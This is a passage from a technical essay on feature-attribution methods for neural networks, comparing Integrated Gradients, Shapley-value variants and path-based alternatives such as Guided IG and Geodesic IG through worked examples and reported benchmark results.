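| Number of children | 3 and 0 | 1.5 | No |
| Element, one-hot | Carbon (1, 0) and oxygen (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | No |

Measured quantities pass this test only with a sensible baseline. If the baseline for blood pressure is 0, the blend at α = 0.1 has a pressure of 14, which no living patient has. Small counts fail the test, but rounding a document's word count from 1,500.5 to a whole number makes no practical difference.

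Fractional inputs are hardest to interpret for categorical features. If carbon is encoded as (1, 0) and oxygen as (0, 1), a network's output at (0.5, 0.5) is not usually the average of its outputs for the two elements, so it generally can't be read as the expected output given an even chance of each.

Even when each feature has a possible value, the combination may be impossible. For example, a patient who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 90 kg has a body mass index (weight divided by height squared) of 27.8. The baseline patient is 1.60 m tall and weighs 50 kg, with an index of 19.5. Their midpoint is 1.70 m, 70 kg and an index of 23.7, but a person of that height and weight has an index of 24.2. This mismatch is small, but a whole-subset input can produce a much larger one. Combining the baseline's height and index with the patient's weight gives a record with an index of 19.5, when the index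 calculated from its height and weight is 35.2.

A blend preserves any linear relation that holds at both ends, such as a total that equals the sum of its parts. The straight path from the baseline to the input stays on the data manifold if the manifold is flat and contains the baseline, but usually leaves it if the manifold is curved.

### How far from the data a blend can be

Suppose the data have 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the length is about √1000 ≈ 31.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all samples therefore lie close to a sphere of radius 31.6, which is a curved manifold.

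If the input and the baseline are two independent samples, averaging them halves the variance of every feature, so the midpoint has a squared length of about 500 and a length of about 22.4. That is 13 standard deviations below the typical length, and the chance that a sample would be so short is less than one in 10⁴¹. The path leaves the shell early. A blend of 90% input and 10% baseline has a length of about 28.6, already four standard deviations below the typical length.

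This effect doesn't show up in two-dimensional pictures. With two features, sample lengths average 1.25 with a spread of 0.66, and midpoint lengths average 0.89, well within the usual range.

For the purposes of learning, the midpoint is off-distribution, even though its probability density is higher than either sample's by a factor of around e²⁵⁰. The normal density is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that practically no samples fall there, and a model trained on these data would have no examples from it.

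Splicing the two samples has no such effect. Because the features are independent, taking 500 features from one sample and 500 from the other gives another ordinary sample, with a length of about 31.6. For these data, whole-subset inputs are realistic and blends are not, which is the opposite of the ranking in the height and weight example.

A model's output can be meaningful even when the input is far from the data. A linear model's score at the midpoint between two inputs is the average of their scores, however far away the training examples are. Photographs also vary in contrast much more than this shell allows, so a low-contrast blend of two photographs is less of an outlier than the calculation might suggest. But distance does remove the usual reason for trusting a model's output, which is that the model did well on similar examples.

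### Models that no binary data can tell apart

The main objection to fractional queries needs only two features. Model B adds a term to model A:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ + 3 · x₁ · (1 − x₁) · x₂

The extra term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so model B has the same corner values as model A. If both features are yes-or-no entries, the two models make the same prediction for every case that can exist, so no training set, test set or later use could distinguish them.

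IG separates them completely. On the diagonal, where both features equal α, the partial derivatives of model B and their integrals are

∂f/∂x₁ = 4α − 6α², so IG₁ = 2 − 2 = 0

∂f/∂x₂ = 4α − 3α², so IG₂ = 2 − 1 = 1

Model A's attributions were 0.5 for each feature. In model B, feature 2 gets all the attribution, even though lowering feature 1 from 1 to 0 still changes the output from 1 to 0.

Replacing the factor 3 with a number c gives attributions of 0.5 − c/6 and 0.5 + c/6, so a suitable c produces any pair of numbers that add up to 1. (The model x₁² · x₂ is the case c = −1.) The binary data therefore fix the total but put no constraint on how it is divided between the features. BShap gives each feature 0.5 for every c.

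One might suspect that training would never produce such an odd polynomial. But a single ReLU shows the same effect:

| Model | Output at the midpoint | IG attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.625 | 0 and 1 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + 9x₂ − 9) | 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

All four models have the same corner values. The two ReLU models also agree at the midpoint, but the last one switches on only at α = 0.9, and from there feature 2 has nine times the gradient. The model that training produces depends on things like the starting weights and the penalty on large weights, so the attribution partly reflects those choices.

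The objection is weaker when the features are continuous and training examples fill the square. Models A and B differ by 0.375 at the midpoint, so examples near it would quickly rule one of them out. The objection grows stronger as more of the path runs through regions without data.

### Describing the function as it is

Defenders of IG reply that an attribution is supposed to describe the function that training produced. Models A and B are different functions, so on this view they should have different attributions, even though they differ only at inputs nobody will ever submit.

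This fits the definition of sameness that Sundararajan and colleagues use, which requires equal attributions for two networks only if they give equal outputs at every input, including fractional ones. By that standard, IG treats models A and B correctly. The reply is also persuasive when a model might really receive a blended input. A camera may go out of focus, a sensor may report half its usual value, and an attacker can feed a network whatever numbers it accepts.

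This reply has a drawback when the inputs are tick boxes, though. For example, a lender might approve a loan only if the applicant has both a job and a guarantor. For an approved applicant, IG gives the job and the guarantor equal credit if the lender uses model A, but gives the job no credit if the lender uses model B. Under either model, the applicant would have been refused without the job. The attribution is accurate about the integral of the function's gradients, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question about the loan.

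The attribution also becomes harder to check, because ordinary tests compare a model's outputs with known answers, and an input such as half a job has no known answer. A developer who wanted a feature to look irrelevant could add a term like model B's without changing any of the model's decisions.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have had much the same argument about whole-subset inputs. It begins when the values for removed features come from a dataset instead of a single baseline. The interventional version draws them without regard to the features that stay:

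v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the features that stay:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If a medical record contains a pregnancy, the interventional version may pair it with a male patient, but the conditional version will not. Shapley values from the conditional version are called conditional-expectation Shapley values. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the interventional choice true to the model and the conditional choice true to the data.

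Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number entered into an algorithm. A patient's weight and blood pressure may depend on each other, but anyone can change one input without changing the other. How the output responds is a causal fact about the algorithm, and finding it requires no knowledge of causes in the world.

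Their simplest example has two bits that are always equal and a model f = x₁ that ignores the second. When both bits are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The interventional version attributes all of this difference to the first bit, while the conditional version attributes 0.25 to each bit because knowing either one is enough to know the output.

Whether the same reasoning permits fractional inputs depends on where the algorithm begins. The molecule network on its own accepts 0.4 of a carbon atom, but a complete program that takes a molecule and encodes it gives the user no way to enter that value.

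Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models. They took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and the interventional version came closer to it. But for a linear model the interventional version computes that same formula, as Chen and colleagues note, so Janzing and colleagues assumed the point in dispute.

On the other side, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the argument from model B. Any relation that the data always satisfy gives an expression that is zero on the data, such as x₁ − x₂ for the two equal bits. Adding this expression to one of the model's inputs changes the model's formula and its outputs off the manifold, but not its outputs on real cases. With n features and a d-dimensional manifold, this produces a family of models, with n(n − d) adjustable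 numbers, that all give the same outputs on the data. Interventional values vary across this family, while conditional values stay the same. For the two bits, switching from f = x₁ to f = x₂ moves all the interventional credit to bit 2 and leaves the conditional values at 0.25 each.

They demonstrated the practical risk on US census records. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the entry for sex. The new network agreed with the old one on over 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate, but its interventional attribution for sex was zero. The conditional attributions hardly changed. Both results are defensible, because the new network had stopped responding to that entry but its predictions still contained nearly the same information about sex, presumably through other entries. An auditor therefore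 can't rule out discrimination from the zero alone.

Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. They generated records with 20 readings, nearly all close to 0 in some records and close to 1 in others. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five readings were switched to the opposite value. An isolation forest model identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the largest attributions. The interventional version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often.

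Frye and colleagues blame the model's uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold, but part of the problem is that a splice of a 0-record and a 1-record is itself an outlier, which the forest may be right to flag. The calculation therefore uses records that are unusual for reasons unrelated to the record under study. Blending would not have avoided this, because halfway between the two groups every reading is close to 0.5, which is ten standard deviations from both groups at a noise level of 0.05.

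Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose, and they give a test case for each side. In the loan case, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much more with the interventional ranking than with the other ranking. This was predictable because the model was a logistic regression, in which the interventional value measures almost exactly this change. The result is still relevant to someone who wants to change the model's answer.

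The other case used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The aim was to find those 40 genes, and the model was only a means of doing so. The conditional ranking found more of them than the interventional ranking did, because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. But the interventional ranking did about as well on a different kind of linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, whereas estimating what the conditional ranking needed took six hours.

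Sarpong and Commey similarly assign interventional values to debugging and conditional values to predictive importance. But Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice "is not a settled matter". He treats the two as different quantities, although he regards extrapolation as a real drawback when the question is which features carry information.

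### The price of asking only realistic questions

One response to the trouble that unrealistic inputs cause is never to use them. Sundararajan and Najmi show what happens then, using the model f = y², which does not depend on x. The input to explain is x = 5, y = 5, which is very rare in the data. The other records all have x = 1 and are evenly divided between y = 1 and y = 2.

| Features known | Matching records | Average output |
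|---|---|---|
| None | All | About 2.5 |
| x = 5 | Only the record itself | 25 |
| y = 5 | Only the record itself | 25 |
| Both | Only the record itself | 25 |

Whichever feature comes first raises the average by 22.5, and the other adds nothing, so each gets half, or 11.25. The unused feature x gets as much credit as y, which determines the output, because in these data x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. Discovering that x makes no difference would require querying the model at x = 1, y = 5, a combination that never occurs, and the conditional version excludes such queries.

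The effect also appears in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi's linear diabetes model, fitted to records from 442 patients, used only three of the ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model of mortality among 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index, but the index received credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

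Whether it is an error to credit an unused feature again depends on the question. Such credit can alert an auditor to a proxy, as in the census experiment. It can also lead someone to conclude that a model uses a person's sex when it doesn't, and when the features it does use correlate with sex only by chance in a small sample.

Conditional values are also difficult to compute. With continuous measurements, hardly any two records match exactly. If every value in a record is unique, knowing any one feature leaves that record as the only match, and all features receive equal attributions regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect. Counting near matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose this.

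Frye and colleagues instead trained neural networks to fill in the missing features or to predict the conditional average directly. These networks work on larger inputs, including images of handwritten digits. On those images, the attributions followed the pen strokes more clearly than interventional attributions did. But the explanation then depends on another trained model, which has its own errors. Plausible-looking results also may not help users. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that conditional values made human analysts significantly more confident without making them more accurate.

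*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that an attribution has to relate to both the model and the structure of the data. A random pattern that follows the directions in which real images vary will look structured but contains no information about the model. A quantity can also strongly affect the model's output without having any meaningful relation to the data.

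Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by re-expressing the data in terms of independent features. Conditional and interventional values are then equal, because knowing one feature gives no information about the others and every splice is a realistic input. This resolves the dispute about whole subsets, but not the question about fractional inputs. Suppose the two features of models A and B are independent coin flips, so that each corner has a probability of one quarter. For the input (1, 1), conditional and interventional Shapley values are both 0.375 for each feature in both models. IG from the baseline (0, 0) still gives the two models different attributions, because it depends on their outputs at fractional inputs. The data do not constrain those outputs, even though they cover every whole-subset input.

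## Do fractional inputs distort attributions in practice?

If the data don't constrain a model's outputs at fractional inputs, attributions that use those outputs can be wrong. IG maps of photographs often look wrong, scattering credit over background pixels or leaving part of the object blank. Distance from the data could cause this, but so could a score that saturates (stops changing) over part of the path, gradients that are steep or erratic even where the score is steady, or a baseline that is a poor substitute for a missing feature. Several of these causes often act on the same path, so a better-looking map alone is not enough to tell which of them a new method has removed.

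### Most of the credit comes from dark images

To measure saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, scaled the brightness of each by a factor α from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and plotted the score that a GoogleNet classifier gave to its top label. Every curve flattened, most of them by about α = 0.2, even for photographs whose final score was well below 1. The softmax, the network's last step, squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, but it alone does not explain the flattening, because the scores before the softmax and the outputs of the intermediate layers flattened too.

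By completeness, the contributions collected between α = 0 and α = 0.2 add up to the change in the score over that stretch. For most of these photographs, that is nearly all of the change along the whole path, so most of the net credit comes from images at less than a fifth of full brightness.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show the same pattern in a later classifier, Inception V4. They divided the path into 500 steps and plotted the running total of all the pixels' attributions. The total climbs steeply at small fractions and then levels off close to f(x) − f(x').

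These measurements establish saturation. They also show why its effect is hard to separate from the effect of distance from ordinary photographs, since with a black baseline the inputs that produce the attributions are also the least like real images.

Saturation alone doesn't distort the exact integral, because a stretch with zero gradients adds nothing to it, but it can distort the numerical approximation. Take the one-feature model min(1, 5x), with baseline 0 and input 1. The exact attribution is 1, but a four-step sum uses the gradients at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where the model is flat, and returns 0. Even with 50 even steps, only 10 fall in the first fifth of the path, the only part where the model isn't flat.

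Other networks saturate later. In a test on 25 active molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues found that their molecule network's score flattened only between α = 0.9 and 1. The network's attributions therefore depend on fractional molecules along most of the path. Their language model's score fluctuated in the middle of the path and settled near the end.

### Features equal to their baseline

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a patient with a blood sugar reading of 0 gets no attribution for it, even though that level would be fatal. In a photograph of a killer whale, a black baseline gives the black parts of the whale zero attribution.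 A baseline of any other constant colour does the same to pixels of that colour.

The baseline alone causes the zero attribution here. BShap makes no fractional queries and also gives zero, because switching a feature to its baseline value doesn't change the input when the two values are equal. The attribution would be zero even for a linear model whose output was reliable everywhere.

Setting each baseline pixel to the value farthest from its real one removes the blind spot. But Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it no longer represents missing features.

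### Large gradients where the score is flat

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found large gradients in the flat part of the path, where one would expect small ones. For one photograph with a black baseline, the score hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1.0, but the gradient stayed large throughout. They report that the gradient's overall size is about ten times that of its component along the path.

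The two facts are compatible because the score's rate of change is a sum of one term per feature, as in the proof of completeness. Large positive terms for some pixels can cancel large negative terms for others, which leaves the score flat. Each pixel's attribution accumulates only its own term, however, so this cancellation does not remove the noise from individual attributions. A pixel's noise cancels only if its own term changes sign along the path. If the signs at 50 steps were independent, averaging would shrink the noise by a factor of about 7. But Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at different fractions for a photograph of a house finch and found that they tended to point in similar directions, which let much of the noise accumulate.

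Two features are enough to reproduce the effect. Model C is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.05 · sin(20π(x₁ − x₂))

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The second term is a ripple that never changes the score by more than 0.05, and it is zero at all four corners and everywhere on the diagonal. On the straight path the score is simply α. But the ripple is steep across the diagonal, where it adds π to one partial derivative and subtracts π from the other. The IG attributions are 3.64 and −2.64, while BShap gives 0.5 to each feature.

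Training might produce Model C even if training examples filled the square, because removing a ripple of height 0.05 would hardly reduce the error. Steep gradients can therefore distort an attribution even when every input on the path is well within the data.

There is also a hint of this in a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues computed the gradient at an undimmed photograph of a reflex camera, and most of the highlighted pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network did not need them. The gradient was therefore misleading even without blending. This is only one image, however. Its gradients were nearly zero at high fractions, unlike those in Kapishnikov and colleagues' example, and we cannot tell from two plots of single images which pattern is typical.

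### Moving the low-gradient features first

Kapishnikov and colleagues propose Guided IG, which changes the path to avoid this noise. It starts at the baseline and computes the gradient there. Among the features that have not yet reached their real values, it selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards the real input. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats the selection until every feature has reached its real value. Each feature's attribution is the sum, over all steps, of its gradient multiplied by how far it moved.

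Each feature only moves from its baseline value towards its real one, so the path stays inside the box between the two inputs. But its Euclidean length can be up to √n times that of IG's path, where n is the number of features. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the limit is a factor of 388. Completeness still holds, and features equal to their baseline still get zero attribution.

On model C the method works well. Feature 2 has the smaller absolute gradient at the start, so it moves first. At x₂ = 1/40 the ripple's slope is zero and both gradients are 0.5. From there the two features rise together, and feature 1 covers the remaining 1/40 at the end. The attributions are 0.55 and 0.45.

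Guided IG does less well on x₁² · x₂, the model with the same corner values as model A. Once both features have moved slightly off zero, feature 2 has the smaller gradient until it reaches 1. Feature 1 therefore moves last and gets all the credit, so the attributions are 1 and 0. IG gives 2/3 and 1/3, and BShap gives 0.5 each. This happens even though the model is neither steep nor noisy. Because Guided IG chooses its path from gradients at fractional inputs, it can increase the influence of outputs that the data do not constrain.

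In their first experiment, Kapishnikov and colleagues used closed paths, which run from a photograph through two random points and back to the same photograph. They define the correct attribution as the average over all paths. For closed paths, this average is zero for every feature, because the attributions from each path cancel those from its reverse. Over 10,000 closed paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's across three networks.

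This test measures noise from gradients. Distance from the data is unlikely to explain the gain, since both methods pass through the same random points. However, the test favours any method that keeps gradients small, because an attribution of zero everywhere would score perfectly.

They also compared attribution maps with regions that people had marked as containing the object or lesion, and scored the match by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An anchored version of Guided IG divides the straight line into segments and applies the method to each one, so the path returns to the line at every anchor.

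| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

On ordinary photographs, Guided IG agreed with the marked regions better than IG did. But on Open Images, an edge detector that never consults the network also beat IG, so agreement with people is weak evidence about what the network uses. A second test revealed the highlighted regions to the network and recorded how fast its score recovered. On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors did worse than IG in that test, 0.634 against 0.694. With 20 anchors it did slightly better than IG, at 0.701, and with 40 it reached 0.734. (Its results in the deletion test that Schut and colleagues ran were mixed as well.)

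The retina column contains the best hint that distance from the training distribution matters. Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced anchors partly to keep the path from straying too far outside that distribution, and on the 165 retina images anchors raised the score from 0.619 to 0.863. Anchors may have helped because dimmed retinas are more realistic than partly assembled ones. But adding SmoothGrad to ordinary IG also lowered the score on these images, to 0.637, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that retinal images may call for sparser maps. The drop may have had more to do with the small size of the lesions than with unrealistic inputs.

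### Different weights on the same line

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps IG's straight path and black baseline, so it cannot improve its maps by moving the path closer to the data. It multiplies the gradient at each α by the score's rate of change there, which gives little weight to the stretch where the score is flat and a lot to the stretch where it rises. It also places more of the sample points on the rising stretch. In one example, 31 of 50 points fall between α = 0 and 0.2.

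The method was tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. For ResNet101, the deletion score fell from 0.181 with IG to 0.108 (lower is better). The insertion score, which measures how fast the network's score rises as pixels are restored in order of attribution, increased from 0.498 to 0.592. Guided IG scored 0.155 on deletion and 0.547 on insertion.

Two changes contributed to this gain, and a separate comparison on ResNet101 tells them apart:

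| Weights | Sample points | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (IG) | Evenly spaced | 0.167 | 0.513 |
| Equal (IG) | Concentrated | 0.146 | 0.532 |
| By rate of change | Evenly spaced | 0.135 | 0.546 |
| By rate of change | Concentrated | 0.110 | 0.586 |

Placing the points better improves IG without changing the integral it approximates, so some of the distortion in a 50-step map is numerical error. Reweighting helps more, by removing noise that accumulates where the score is flat, as in Kapishnikov and colleagues' photograph.

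This method puts most of the weight on the darkest images, so it should have made the maps worse if distance from ordinary photographs were the main cause of bad maps. For one photograph, Walker and colleagues thought the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gave an excellent explanation. Left-IG, an older method in their comparison, drops the part of the path after the score reaches 90% of its final value. This discards the blends most like the real photograph, but Left-IG still improved on IG, with a deletion score of 0.148 and an insertion score of 0.535.

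This is the strongest evidence here against distance as the main cause, at least for dimmed photographs. It does not extend to blends with no natural counterpart, such as a double exposure or a fractional molecule. The network may also handle darkness well enough that dimmed photographs are less off-distribution for it than their pixel values suggest.

The method has its own drawbacks. Walker and colleagues claim that it keeps completeness as long as the score never falls, but its attributions add up to the integral of the score's squared rate of change along the path. If the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the path and then stays flat, they add up to 5 instead of 1. Where the score falls, the weight is negative, so features that lower the score there receive positive credit. Reweighting also cannot remove noise from the stretch where the score rises. In model C the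 score rises at a constant rate, so every weight is 1 and the attributions remain 3.64 and −2.64.

### A metric derived from the model

Geodesic IG, which Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, proposed and have since revised, chooses the entire path so as to avoid steep regions. A geodesic is a shortest path under some rule for measuring length. Their rule measures a small step δ by how much it changes the score. In matrix form,

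G = ∇f · ∇fᵀ, and the length of δ is √(δᵀGδ) = |∇f · δ|

The length of a path γ from baseline to input is then

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |d/dt f(γ(t))| dt

which is the total rise and fall of the score along the way. If the score goes from 0 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 1, the length is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6. No path can be shorter than |f(x) − f(x')|, and every path on which the score never reverses has exactly that length.

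There are usually many shortest paths. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the model is flat, but non-uniqueness is much more common than that, because any step perpendicular to the gradient has zero length. In model C the score rises steadily along the diagonal, so IG's straight line is already a shortest path, and choosing it keeps all of IG's noise.

They also propose a new condition, which they call No-Cancellation Completeness:

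Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |f(x) − f(x')|

Ordinary completeness allows one feature to have a very large positive attribution and another a very large negative one, as in model C. The new condition rules this out because, together with completeness, it requires all non-zero attributions to have the same sign. By their theorem, a smooth path satisfies the condition if and only if it is a geodesic under the metric above, provided that a geodesic exists and the gradient is non-zero except at isolated points.

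The proof depends on the false claim that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. A shortest path does not have to be parallel to the gradient, and often no path parallel to the gradient connects the two inputs. If the claim were true, each feature's contribution at every step would be its squared partial derivative times a common factor, so all the contributions would have the same sign.

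For f = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the partial derivatives are always 1 and −1, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, while the score changes by 1. No path satisfies the condition, including the straight line, which is a geodesic because the score rises steadily along it. A path parallel to the gradient would leave the baseline in the direction (1, −1) and never reach the input.

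The converse is also false. If f(x) = x and the path goes from 0 up to 2 and back to 1, the attribution is 1, which satisfies the condition. But the path's length is 3, so it is not a geodesic.

The first example also shows that the condition is too strict. If feature 1 is income and feature 2 is debt, the debt lowers the applicant's score, so its negative attribution is correct. Cancellation is a fault only when the opposing attributions come from noise.

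### How Geodesic IG finds a path

In practice, Geodesic IG minimises a different quantity from the length in the theorem. For models with few features, Salek and Enguehard draw a set of points and connect each one to its nearest neighbours. They give each connection a weight equal to its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it, then use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight. Steep regions add more weight whatever the direction of travel. In model C, the gradient's size is 4.5 on the diagonal and 0.71 on the parallel line where x₂ is larger by 1/40, so the lowest-weight path would leave the diagonal much as Guided IG does. The practical method can therefore reduce noise even though the theorem fails.

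Images have too many features for such a graph, so the method starts from the straight line and adjusts the points along it to minimise an energy. This energy combines the distance from the straight line with a term meant to penalise large gradients. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward large gradients, contrary to the accompanying text.) The method searches for low-energy paths using a sampling technique called stochastic variational inference. A further penalty keeps the ends of the path from drifting away from the baseline and the input. Salek and Enguehard describe these paths as heuristic approximations.

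Unlike Guided IG's paths, Geodesic IG's paths can leave the box between baseline and input, so they can give credit to features that equal their baseline. For a photograph of black jets with a black baseline, IG gave the jets no credit, but Geodesic IG gave them some. The detour outside the box can produce credit of any size. For example, model A, x₁ · x₂, scores 0 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (0, 1), and every path inside the box gives both features zero credit. But a path that raises x₁ to k, then raises x₂ to 1, then returns x₁ to 0 gives x₁ a credit of −k and x₂ a credit of k. Salek and Enguehard's printed formula for the graph version multiplies by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which would give zero credit to any feature that equals its baseline, whereas the formula in their theorem uses each feature's changes along the path.

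### Half-moons and photographs

Salek and Enguehard first tested the method on the half-moons dataset, which has 10,000 points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a small network to tell the crescents apart, and its output was almost flat except at the boundary between them. Points well inside one crescent had nearly the same score, but IG gave them very different attributions, depending on how much of the straight line from the baseline to each point ran along the steep boundary.

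Their measure, purity, ranks the test points by total absolute attribution and takes the top half. It is the share of these points that the network assigns to the upper crescent. They report the area under the purity curve for noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65. Dividing that area by the range gives the average purity:

| Method | Average purity |
|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, graph version | 89% |
| Occlusion (removing one feature at a time) | 87% |
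| Geodesic IG, sampling version | 84% |
| IG | 81% |
| Enhanced IG | 78% |
| Guided IG | 60% |
| Random | 50% |

Like the graph version, Enhanced IG builds a path by hopping between neighbouring points, with the same number of neighbours, but it ignores the model's gradients. It did not improve on the straight line, so staying close to sampled points was not enough by itself, whereas the graph version, which also avoids steep gradients, did improve on it. Salek and Enguehard also report that the graph version's advantage grows with the noise. At high noise the crescents merge and the data fill the space between them, so distance from the data can't explain why IG does worse there.

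But purity is biased toward Geodesic IG, which was designed to satisfy the no-cancellation condition. Any method that satisfies this condition gets a total absolute attribution equal to the change in score, so it will rank the points almost perfectly by class. Guided IG's poor result is also a warning that avoiding large gradients one feature at a time can fail badly.

The photographic test used 100 images from Pascal VOC 2012 and a ConvNeXt classifier. It masked between 1% and 65% of each image's pixels, choosing those with the largest absolute attributions. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls after masking, and the log-odds score summarises how strongly the remaining image counts against the class, with higher values being better for both.

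| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG | 0.27 | 1.44 | About 840 s |
| Input × gradient | 0.21 | 1.28 | Under 1 s |
| IG | 0.21 | 1.25 | About 1 s |
| Guided IG | 0.20 | 1.18 | About 5 s |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 | |

Geodesic IG beats the next best method on both measures, by 29% and 12.5%. Salek and Enguehard give the second figure as 15%, which is the gain over IG. They argue that gains of this size are statistically meaningful for 100 images, but they report no confidence intervals. They also lacked the computing power to tune the method, which needed 23 GPU-hours for these images.

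Input × gradient uses a single gradient at the real photograph and no fractional inputs, and it did as well as IG. If fractional inputs were the main problem, removing them should have helped. But the harm from saturation may have roughly offset the benefit of a realistic input, or masking tests may be too crude to detect the difference. Geodesic IG's lead may also come partly from black pixels, to which IG cannot assign any attribution, so the test does not isolate the effect of steep gradients either.

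### A path set by predicted probabilities

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), the newest of these methods, starts at the real photograph instead of a baseline image and changes it until the network's predicted probabilities are nearly equal for every class. It spaces the steps by the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Under this measure, the square roots of the probabilities form a point on a sphere, and the shortest route between two distributions is an arc of a great circle.

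For a network that is certain of one class out of 1,000, the probability of that class drops to about 52% halfway along the arc. The arc spreads the fall in confidence over its whole length, which addresses saturation. At each step, the method solves for a change to the photograph that moves the prediction towards the next point on the arc. It limits the size of the change and penalises rough, speckled patterns. Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the path's endpoint, where the predictions may not be uniform.

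Martino and Tschiatschek compared the method with ten others on six ImageNet networks. They used insertion and deletion tests that also check whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. The method had the best average insertion score on five of the six networks, and it beat Geodesic IG on both tests on every network. Its results were less favourable on the ordinary scores, which leave out the check on attribution sizes. On Inception-v3, its ordinary deletion score (lower is better) was 0.240, compared with 0.271 for IG and 0.174 for Blur IG, a method that gradually sharpens a blurred photograph. The test removed pixels by blurring them, which may have helped Blur IG.

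Without smoothing, the method did worse on both versions of the magnitude test and on ordinary insertion for all six networks, and its path filled the images with speckle. So the Fisher–Rao path does not explain the gains by itself. Smoother images may be closer to real photographs, which would support distance as the explanation. But smoother changes also produce smoother maps, which might score better for unrelated reasons.

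### Does avoiding steep regions remove the effect of distance?

Gradients may be steeper far from the training data, because training constrains a network mainly near its examples. A path that avoids steep regions might therefore succeed because it stays closer to that data. The scores above cannot test this, because they do not measure how far each path's inputs are from the data.

The link is also unreliable in both directions. Model C is steep where the data may be plentiful, and a classifier can be steep close to real examples because it has to separate similar photographs with different labels. Yes-or-no data cannot distinguish model A from x₁² · x₂, but both are gentle, so a method that looks for large gradients finds nothing there.

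The evidence from photographs therefore supports saturation and gradient noise as causes of bad attribution maps, and gives little reason to treat distance from the training data as the main cause when the baseline is black. It does not show that fractional inputs are harmless in general. A direct test would vary how much of the path the training data cover while keeping the input, the baseline and the true function fixed.

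The simulation that Feng and colleagues used could be a starting point, because its data come from a known formula. One group of networks would train on examples from the whole region, and another on equally many examples with none near the straight path. IG attributions computed from the formula itself would be the correct answers. If the second group's errors were larger, the missing data would be responsible. Recording the gradients along the path would show whether those networks had become steep or had learned gentle but wrong slopes. Guided IG and Geodesic IG would not avoid gentle but wrong slopes.

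For photographs, one could train two copies of a classifier, one with dimmed images added at every brightness and one without. If a small mark in each image determined the label, the correct attribution would be known. The extra training would also change where the score saturates, so one would have to match the two networks' score curves before concluding that any difference in their attributions came from the dimmed images' distance from the training data.

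## Does a path that stays near the data solve the problem?

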